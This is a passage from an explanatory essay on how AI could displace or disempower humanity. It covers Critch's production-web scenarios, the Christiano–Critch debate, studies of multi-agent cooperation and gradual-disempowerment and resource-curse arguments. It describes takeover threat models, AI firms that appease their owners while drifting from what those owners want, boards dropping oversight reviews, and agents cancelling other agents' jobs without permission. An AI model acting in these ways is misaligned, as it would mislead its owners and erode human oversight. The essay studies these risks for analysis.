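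*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives an example of less intelligent organisms prevailing over more intelligent ones. Some 370 million years ago, in the Late Devonian, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example is a good argument against the view that intelligence decides which species survive, but it does little to answer the worry about incidental displacement, since the plants had no goals and competed with hardly any of the animals they killed.

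Richards and colleagues make a stronger argument about dependence. People supply AI with electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent AI would have good reason to keep people alive, just as people have good reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Machines would have to run the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories before AI could manage without people, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. If this is right, the first premise is false for now. But people would lose this protection once the premise became true, and companies have strong incentives to automate those industries one at a time.

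There are far more chickens and cattle than there would be without farming, so perhaps AI would also find a use for people. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, replies that being useful does not guarantee a good life. Farmers have bred some chickens with breasts so heavy that the birds cannot walk. Usefulness may also not last, since people would keep far fewer cows if they could make beef and milk more cheaply without them. *But why would the AI kill us?* responds similarly to the point that humans have not killed all the cows, noting that the number of horses fell after the car arrived.

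The horse is a fair example of role displacement, but it doesn't fit a theory of extinction well, because horses became far fewer without dying out. They survived because some people like them. MIRI accepts this and says that once machines had taken over their work, horses depended on human sentiment. What happens to people would then depend largely on whether AI had even a mild liking for them, and on how few resources it would need to act on that liking.

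Although rats and pigeons aren't useful to people and most people don't like them, they can live alongside us because cities are warm and full of edible rubbish. A world built for machines would also be warm, but its solar farms and data centres would produce no waste that people could eat.

### What people can do that ants cannot

Unlike the ants in Hawking's example of a dam that floods an anthill, people can object to being displaced. They own land, sign contracts, go to court, vote and strike, and if all else fails they can fight. They also decide what machines to build and what to build into them, a kind of control that marsupials never had over their rivals.

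In Moravec's version, the danger to people depends mostly on what they own. In the invented example, someone who owns the hectare receives $20,000 a year in rent and can pay $2,000 for the land that grows his food. People are in danger if they own nothing and their work no longer earns them enough. Moravec also expected robot companies to move to places that people dislike because they are too hot, cold, dry or remote, and later into space, which would give the companies less reason to bid for farmland.

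However, property rights protect only what the law treats as property. Farmers in Karnataka owned their fields but still lost their water to their neighbours' pumps. Similarly, no one owns the temperature of the atmosphere, so waste heat from machines elsewhere could ruin a family's harvest even if the family still owned its farm and no company had outbid it for anything.

Property and contracts also need someone to enforce them. The analogy with animals is strongest where an AI, or the people who command it, can take land without consequences, because the owners are then in much the same position as the ants. Otherwise, people can bargain, and they can tax the machines. But Moravec's warning about taxes applies to countries as much as to small communities. A country that taxes robot companies to support its people may lose those companies to a country with lower taxes.

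## The view that competition alone could push people out

Countries that undercut each other's taxes to attract robot companies may all end up worse off. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks competition among AI-run companies could go wrong in a similar way and end in human extinction. He made this argument in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where "multipolar" means that many powerful companies or states are involved. In the stories he uses to illustrate it, no single AI takes over the world, and no single person or machine causes the outcome.

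### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take turns at the front without changing the group's destination. Someone who wanted one member to eat elsewhere might find it easier to persuade the whole group than that one person.

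If an economy works like this, correcting or shutting down one AI system may achieve little, because another will take over its role. Critch thinks a feedback loop keeps such a process going in the same direction. In an economy, that loop is competitive pressure. Companies that produce faster and more cheaply grow, and the others copy them or shrink. Critch also says that some of these processes are good for people, and he supports a proposal to make organisations compete to find ways to regulate AI.

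### The production web

In Critch's main story, technology companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually they form a network that needs nothing from outside, which Critch calls the production web. It includes firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, these firms replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

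At first people live well, because the web sells them many goods very cheaply. The firms roughly aim to maximise production, but their exact aims are encoded in networks of numbers, set during training, that nobody can interpret. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition law doesn't help, because it covers harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even company directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

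By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have to keep people happy, so less of what they produce goes to people. Industry gradually uses up or ruins things that people need but machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

The story starts with role displacement and ends with resource displacement, which Critch says much less about. Oxygen is unlikely to run out, since using up the oxygen in the air would take tens of thousands of years at the rate people burn fuel today. Farmland and fresh water would become scarce much sooner.

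### The same ending by other routes

Critch then retells the story with the steps changed. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut down the production web, but that would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

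A faster variant takes about two years. Automated trading organisations become popular by giving people free houses and cars, then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and people die out here too.

The variants are meant to show that the order of events doesn't matter. If competition will eventually automate both management and engineering, a law protecting managers changes only which is automated first. In that case, people can also predict the general direction of events without knowing the details, and they should try to weaken the competitive pressure itself.

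Critch's stories are illustrations, and he chose how each one ends. They share some assumptions, notably that the most automated firm wins and that regulators everywhere fall behind. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt against changes they dislike.

### An economy without customers

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how companies with no human customers could sell to one another. Critch cites it as a forerunner. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because each change is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy grows,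 but hardly any of what it produces is for people.

In Alexander's simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 30 tonnes before it wears out, the two companies can triple in size with each generation of robots without selling anything to a person.

But Alexander doubted that a whole economy would get into this state. People finance the first companies, which exist to sell to people, and later companies exist to supply those. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop of companies, so one would have to form by accident. Alternatively, if each company in a long chain of suppliers serves the next one slightly badly, the company at the far end might be doing something no human wants. He also expected people to remain the ultimate shareholders. He did not think the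 future would be like this, mainly because he expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy could develop.

### Why companies would let their owners starve

If people still own the companies in the production web, there needs to be a reason they get nothing. Two AI safety researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, raised this problem in the comments on Critch's article. Kosoy thought the story described ordinary misalignment, since the management software clearly did not serve the people who used it. Christiano agreed and asked Critch at which decision an AI serving its owners would start to harm them.

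Christiano accepted that competition would make firms invest heavily, but argued that this does not determine who receives the proceeds. A firm that serves its shareholders can automate completely, trade with other automated firms and still pay out when its owners want to spend. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive could also explain to the board what was likely to happen. People already compete and trade with one another, and Christiano asked why obedient machines would do worse.

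Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, if each decision at a company preserved 99.99% of what the owners want, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. But if the board reviewed the company after every 100 decisions and corrected whatever had gone wrong, the figure would never fall below 99%.

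Much depends on those reviews, but Critch expects boards to give them up. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop letting their AIs act this way, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may make harder. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between companies, because each AI has followed its board's instructions.

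Christiano still called such an AI misaligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. The disagreement is partly about what "misaligned" means, but another reader suggested that it also depends on how hard the reviews are. If one team can do a review in a couple of days, an AI that needs reviewing is only slightly misaligned, but if a review takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the problem is much closer to the one Christiano described.

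Christiano published his own story soon afterwards, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected, yet the outcome is still worse than he expected. Critch agreed with a reader who thought both men's stories would be much less plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination. They differed mainly over which problem more researchers should work on.

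*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models mathematically how much alignment people would need. The amount never falls, and can rise, as AI becomes more independent of people, as its bargaining power grows, or as conflict becomes more harmful to people. Alignment has to be nearly perfect only if no amount of resources would satisfy the AI's goal. Critch's production maximisers would have a goal like that, but a firm whose owners want a comfortable life would not.

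### How strongly competition punishes caring for people

A second disagreement is about how strong competition is. Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a company very little, so a company that did so would fall behind very slowly. He imagined an investor who saves 95% of his income in a world where the average is 99%. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to saving, the loss is smaller, about a third.

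Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger while AI was spreading. He imagined two rival countries whose cultures both want to preserve those values. In one, a group that cares mainly about efficiency develops fully automated companies and makes the country more powerful. The easiest way for the other country to keep up is to copy that group. The efficiency-minded groups in both countries want much the same thing, so they also cooperate more easily than the countries themselves do.

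Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation, because an American firm that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites a closer case, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. Here companies cooperate at their customers' expense. However, this makes money for shareholders and usually means producing less, whereas Critch's firms produce as much as they can.

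Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought governments would intervene. The United States and its allies produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion, so a few governments could force companies to slow down. Governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. If each leader had an honest AI adviser, they would all know they were about to die. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he thought it unlikely.

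### Two boards and a payoff table

A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Two rival companies each have an AI chief executive, and each board decides whether to keep its regular check-ins with the AI. If both boards keep them, each company is worth 6 to its owners. A company that drops check-ins while its rival keeps them moves faster and takes business worth 3 from the rival. But an unchecked AI also makes harmful decisions that cost the owners of each company 2, for instance through pollution that affects them all.

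| | B keeps check-ins | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A drops them | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever its rival does, a board is better off by 1 if it drops its check-ins, because it wins or keeps business worth 3 and bears 2 of the harm. Both boards therefore drop them, and each company ends up worth 2 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

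Some changes to the payoffs remove the trap and others don't:

| Change | Both keep | One drops (dropper, keeper) | Both drop | What the boards do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 each | 7, 1 | 2 each | Both drop |
| Faster check-ins, so dropping them wins business worth only 1 | 6 each | 5, 3 | 2 each | Both keep |
| A fine of 2 for dropping them | 6 each | 5, 1 | 0 each | Both keep |
| A contract: whoever drops them alone pays the other 2 | 6 each | 5, 3 | 2 each | Both keep |
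| Each AI stops harming its own owners but still harms the rival's | 6 each | 9, 1 | 4 each | Both drop, and both lose |
| Unchecked AI harms nobody | 6 each | 9, 3 | 6 each | Both drop, at no cost |

If each AI serves its own owners perfectly but still harms other people, the trap remains. Both companies do better, getting 4 instead of 2, but the temptation to drop check-ins grows from 1 to 3. This supports Critch's view that aligning each AI with its owners is not enough. Christiano and Kosoy could answer that owners who stood to lose this much would have their AIs negotiate a contract. Kosoy suggested that people could let AI that already served them well design cooperative AI.

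The fine works only if it applies to both companies. If A's country imposes it and B's does not, A keeps its check-ins and is worth 1, while B drops them and is worth 7. A's government then has a reason to abolish the fine, as countries do in Critch's variant.

It can also help if the boards face this choice every year. Suppose each will drop check-ins for good once the other has. Each board then does best to keep them as long as there is at least a one-in-five chance of another year. However, each board has to be able to see what the other is doing, and the threat is useless if a company can win the whole market in one year. The table also covers only the companies' owners, so a contract that suits both boards could still be bad for everyone who owns no shares.

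### What happens when AI agents face such traps

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models in four games of this kind, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each model told to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always chose the selfish option when they played a game only once. Overall, the models achieved only 7% of what they could have gained by cooperating fully.

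The figure rose when the researchers changed the rules. It reached 59% when players faced the same partner repeatedly, 70% when they could delegate to a mediator that played for them, and 80% when they could make binding contracts. It rose only to between 23% and 32% when partners changed but players could see their records. The researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, and cooperation rose to 99% or more under repeated play, mediation and contracts.

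This lends some support to Kosoy's argument, especially because the models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. But the experimenters enforced the results. In the production web, somebody would have to enforce contracts between powerful companies in different countries. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that these rules make cooperation possible for selfish players, but that everyone acting selfishly remains a stable outcome.

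Larger groups did worse in a simulation that had no contracts or communication. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller models to write strategies, some for the good of the group and some for the user alone, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In a game about a shared resource such as a forest, groups of 4 reached 91% of the best possible result on the researchers' scale, while groups of 64 reached 15%. Contributions to a public good fell similarly, from 65% to 4%. The simulation probably exaggerates the competitive pressure, because real users might stay with a familiar assistant and would not always copy the highest earner.

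Strategies written for the good of the group did not always prevent the problem. When groups of 64 consisted entirely of such strategies written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the result for the shared resource was only about 50%. The other two models' strategies of this kind did well at every group size.

In a more realistic experiment, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent working for several people with separate agents working for one person each. In one task, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Separate agents also did worse at scheduling urgent patients in a full clinic, making group bookings and merging software changes before a deadline.

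Competition explains only part of this. Some models did cancel or shrink other agents' jobs without permission, several times per run, but Opus 5 never did. Passivity was a bigger problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Simple remedies often worked. The smaller teams did better than the single agent when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value, and clearer instructions raised the clinic's success rate with Opus 5 from about 70% to 95%. The trap Critch describes would be harder to fix, because a company that followed better instructions would lose business.

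Other studies also find that groups can behave worse than their members:

- *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tests simulated companies staffed by AI agents. Its title gives the main finding.
- *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) looks at diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a team leaves a problem for the others to deal with.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) finds that some more capable models help others less, even when helping is free and their instructions say to cooperate. Tiny rewards for helping improved matters.
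- *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents that each draw on a shared reserve to meet their own needs and together run it down, much as the farmers in Karnataka did with groundwater.

Scarcity seems to make the effects of competition worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) finds that more sophisticated agents can worsen the overload of a scarce resource, but that overload almost disappears when the resource is plentiful. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li and Acquisti, 2026) reports a simulation of competing vending businesses in which 12.6% of the emails between AI agents were labelled as misaligned. The odds of a misaligned email were about 1.6 times as high when a business was short of stock, and they increased by about the same factor when it was replying to a misaligned email.

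Trivedi and colleagues conclude that an AI can perfectly match its specification, including the specified values, and still make things worse when others react to it. They imagine booking systems that reserve restaurant tables nobody will use. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry while tables sit empty. The experiments support their view of what happens by default, but none tests Christiano's main claim. The agents were dividing up points, computing time or appointments, and no agent had an owner who would die unless the agent warned him and negotiated a way out.

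### Industrial dehumanization and the people who would accept it

Another reason obedient AI might not be enough, Critch argued in 2024, is that some of the people it obeys may not mind if humanity dies out. He expects companies to gradually automate every industry that machines need, including mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education, would shrink. He calls this industrial dehumanization and wants to counter it partly by strengthening the industries that care for people.

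Critch estimated about a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first highly capable AI systems and go extinct as a result. He estimated a further 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. By these estimates, humanity has a 15% chance of survival, and even if it keeps control of the early systems, it has about a 77% chance of dying out later (50 divided by 65). He expected the process to become irreversible most probably in the 2030s and the last people to die in the 2040s.

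These numbers are Critch's personal judgement, not derived from data or a model. He attributed his confidence about the timing of AI to years of studying and practising forecasting. The numbers have also risen a great deal since 2021, when he gave a chance of at least 10% to extinction this century through rival cultures giving up control of their technology, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single AI. The two sets of questions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the increase.

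Critch calls the acceptance of human extinction "successionism", because its supporters regard machines as humanity's successors. He says some people care more about their own goals or their group's than about what happens to everyone else. Others think only of the short term, believe humanity deserves to disappear, or see AI as its children. He also expects some people to fall in love with AI systems and see human extinction as a beautiful sacrifice. People with different motives could work together on the same technology without discussing them.

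He estimates that between 1% and 10% of people would knowingly tolerate the process. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and possibly as many as 10%, feel comfortable with causing extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. People who say such a thing in conversation also might not act on it.

This changes the 2021 argument, in which nobody had to want or even accept the outcome. If powerful people knowingly let humanity die out, the deaths are still a side effect of their other aims, but competition alone no longer causes them. The change also answers Christiano's question about why a company's AI would let its owners starve, at least for owners who value something else above their own survival.

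One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. In the reader's view, these people would mainly need to agree in time that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it. Critch expects the minority to gain power as the process continues, because they would automate industries that other people wanted humans to keep running.

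## The view that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Critch's 2024 argument relies partly on some people being willing to tolerate human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of society, even if almost nobody wanted that, because institutions would no longer need them. Their paper appeared in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML published a position-paper version later that year.

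### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
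4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do, which makes the harm worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A rich industry, for instance, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could permanently lose their influence over them, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

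The unintended influence in claim 2 is called implicit alignment. A government funded by income tax collects more when citizens are healthy and skilled, whether or not the finance minister cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this influence because they have never seen a society without it. Every economy so far has needed most adults to work. When a government builds a hospital, it is hard to tell how much of the decision is due to voters, kindness or the need for healthy workers, because all three have usually been present.

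This could happen without any AI deceiving anyone. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, illustrates the argument with a financial firm whose AI traders beat its rivals' human ones, and with politicians who use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later in the scenario, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. Until then, people see no signs that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

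### What ties economies, cultures and states to people

People influence the economy as workers, customers and owners. Firms have to pay their workers, and other firms compete to make what those workers want to buy. Earlier machines mostly took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in almost every job, including any new ones. People without wages would have little to spend, so firms would have less reason to make things for them.

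Culture depends on people because they create ideas, stories and customs and decide which to pass on. A custom that ruins everyone who follows it tends to die out. If AI systems write most of what people read, recommend it to them and keep them company, ideas could spread because they suit the software or hold people's attention, even if they harm people.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, which gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results and weakened trust in institutions, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at a more limited and more easily observed problem, conversations in which relying on an AI assistant distorts users' picture of reality or leads them to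 value judgements that are not really their own. A user can recover from such a conversation by talking to someone else, but the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also affect the people the user might turn to.

States need citizens in at least three ways. Citizens pay most of the taxes, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to educate them and let them innovate. They serve as soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. They staff the courts and offices that apply the law, and can resist orders they think are wrong. AI could replace citizens in all three roles. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police and courts would be more capable than today's governments and depend much less on its citizens' cooperation.

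Kulveit and colleagues think people would try to use one system to correct another, which would put more strain on the second. If wages disappeared, for example, a government could pay everyone an income. People would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, and they would have to keep its support without being able to strike. Meanwhile, the companies it had to tax could spend part of their profits on lobbying and on the media that voters see.

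### Losing influence and losing necessities

Kulveit and colleagues apply their distinction between relative disempowerment (losing influence) and absolute disempowerment (losing necessities) to all three systems:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of what the economy produces | People cannot afford food, land or energy |
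| Culture | People enjoy what AI makes but have little effect on which ideas spread | The ideas that spread are harmful to people |
| State | Citizens receive good services but cannot change policy | The state neglects people or treats them as an obstacle |

A hypothetical country shows how economic displacement could go from a relative loss to an absolute one. The country produces $100 billion of goods a year. People receive $80 billion of that as income and spend $20 billion on food, housing and energy. AI then raises output to $1,000 billion, of which people receive $120 billion through benefits and investments. Their share has fallen from 80% to 12%, but their income has risen by half. If automated firms' demand for land and electricity then raises the cost of the same necessities to $130 billion, people can no longer afford them all, even though their income is still $120 billion.

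A small share is therefore dangerous only when the owners of the other 88% want the same things that people need and people have no political means of stopping them. Relative disempowerment matters in this argument mainly because it would remove those means before anyone went hungry.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job, would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

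Schooling illustrates the first reason. Suppose a government spends $20,000 on a child's education, which raises her lifetime earnings by $100,000. If it taxes earnings at 30%, it gets back $30,000. If AI pushes wages down until the same education adds only $20,000 to her earnings, the government gets back $6,000 and loses $14,000. Drago and Laine reason this way in reply to the claim that parents will always want human teachers. They agree that parents will, but doubt that anyone will have an incentive to fund the schools. Parents who can vote may insist on schools anyway, so the argument depends heavily on the second reason.

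Drago and Laine compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing what its people produce. Like oil, AGI would need a great deal of capital, and a few companies and governments would control it. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' public finances become more like those of the resource states.

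They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and it has to prepare for when the oil runs out. AI could run the army and ministries itself, and it would keep improving instead of running out.

### What political scientists have found about oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government can fund itself without its citizens. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. He cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. He also reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960, although countries with modest oil wealth, such as Mexico, had done so.

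Researchers are less sure why. The most common explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, while governments that try to raise taxes face demands for a say in return. Ross calls the cross-country statistical evidence for this "somewhat fragile". Smaller studies give it some support. In a field experiment in Blora, a district of Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not. In Brazil, when municipalities received 10% more in windfall-like federal transfers, the corruption found by random audits rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

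The main challenge came from *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011). Countries differ in many ways besides oil, so the paper compared each country with its own past, using data that went back to 1800, and found no resource curse. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the result depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When the paper counted as producers only countries with at least $500 of oil production per person, the other countries' rate was five times that of the producers.

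They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized control of oil revenue that had gone mostly to foreign companies. Revenue from AI also goes to companies now, so a state would have to capture it before it could live on it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, warn that AI companies can avoid tax by moving ownership of their digital assets to countries with low rates. Automation could therefore leave many governments short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises output by 12% but shifts income from wages to capital, which many countries tax less. If foreigners own all the added capital, the strain on public finances grows even when the government provides no extra services. Such a government would still need taxes from its citizens, who would have less money to pay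 them.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of the small states there may be separate countries because of oil, while similar places without it became parts of larger states and so are missing from the data. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a political resource curse, and they think oil may have helped some recent democracies to consolidate. Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

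The sides disagree less about established democracies, where oil seems to do much less damage. Researchers at the universities of Sussex and Copenhagen followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010. According to the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing*, giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll write that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. They trace the threats to its democracy to ethnic division and its electoral system.

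Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry, on why other countries may find this hard to copy. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and working courts, when it discovered oil. On this evidence, AI would be most likely to entrench governments that are already authoritarian, and countries with strong institutions would have a fair chance of sharing the proceeds.

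But oil never replaced Norwegian workers. About 70% of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still teach the children and serve in the army. The oil states are evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but not of what happens when it can also do without their labour and obedience. The good results in democracies are therefore less reassuring than they look.

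### Whether people without influence would lose their living

Many people in oil states have little political influence but live well. Irwin and colleagues wrongly claim that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's record is one of the best counterexamples.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor around 1970, had long-serving autocrats, and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

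Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan faced an armed left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and he used public services to win people over. Omanis had little formal say in government, but the threat of rebellion gave him a reason to provide for them. Eibl and Hertog find that oil-rich rulers generally provide generous welfare when revolutionary movements threaten them.

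Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed. AI would also help governments spot rebels early, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. If they are right, people could lose both their economic value and their power to disrupt, and would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

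Even so, goodwill might be enough to keep people alive if doing so cost a tiny fraction of what the machines produced. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded better clinics and didn't provide them. Child deaths there still fell by more than half under a government that did very little for most people, which shows how far neglect can be from causing extinction.

### Whether votes and property would last

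Retired people in democracies still vote, own houses and receive pensions, so a group's rights can outlast its labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and whose taxes pay for the pensions. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when hardly anyone works.

Votes could lose their influence even if governments kept holding elections. Voters could be choosing between parties that all follow the same AI advice, or that are afraid to tax companies that could leave. Established democracies have kept their elections through oil booms, which suggests that the institutions are fairly durable, but this is weaker evidence that election results would still make much difference.

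Property rights may not be reliable protection either. The big Western oil companies held legal contracts for the oil they pumped, but from the 1960s to the late 1970s almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized their assets. Such seizures can be good for a country's people if the state serves them. They also show that legal ownership protects people only while those with the power to seize their property choose not to.

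Writers who share the general worry disagree about who would keep their wealth. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that owning capital will not save people from disempowerment. If Laine is right, people who already own a good deal are fairly safe and the rest are in trouble. Millidge's view puts the owners at risk too, but it requires them to lose control of the systems that manage their wealth.

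### Whether AI needs aims of its own

If a few people control AI and no longer need everyone else, that is enough for most people to lose their income or influence. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to be human, at least for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise note that AI can shift power between people without acting independently, since surveillance, prediction and persuasion strengthen whoever operates them. Most people could therefore be harmed even if the AI perfectly obeys those who control it.

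For humanity to lose influence, the people at the top have to lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could cause this even if no AI plots against leaders. A president who ignored the AI's advice would fall behind one who followed it, so presidents would still sign the orders but decide less and less of what was in them. This is the weaker part of the argument because, as in Christiano's objection to Critch, an obedient AI would warn the president.

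Obedient AI alone is even less likely to lead to extinction. A dictator with full control of the machines might let most people starve, but he would presumably feed himself and his family. Everyone would die only if nobody could direct enough machines to stay alive, or if those who could no longer wanted to. That would require AI with its own aims, competition intense enough to override everyone's aims, or the willing successors Critch objects to. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose influence without any scheming by AI, but a much weaker one that everyone could die that way.

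### When delegation becomes permanent

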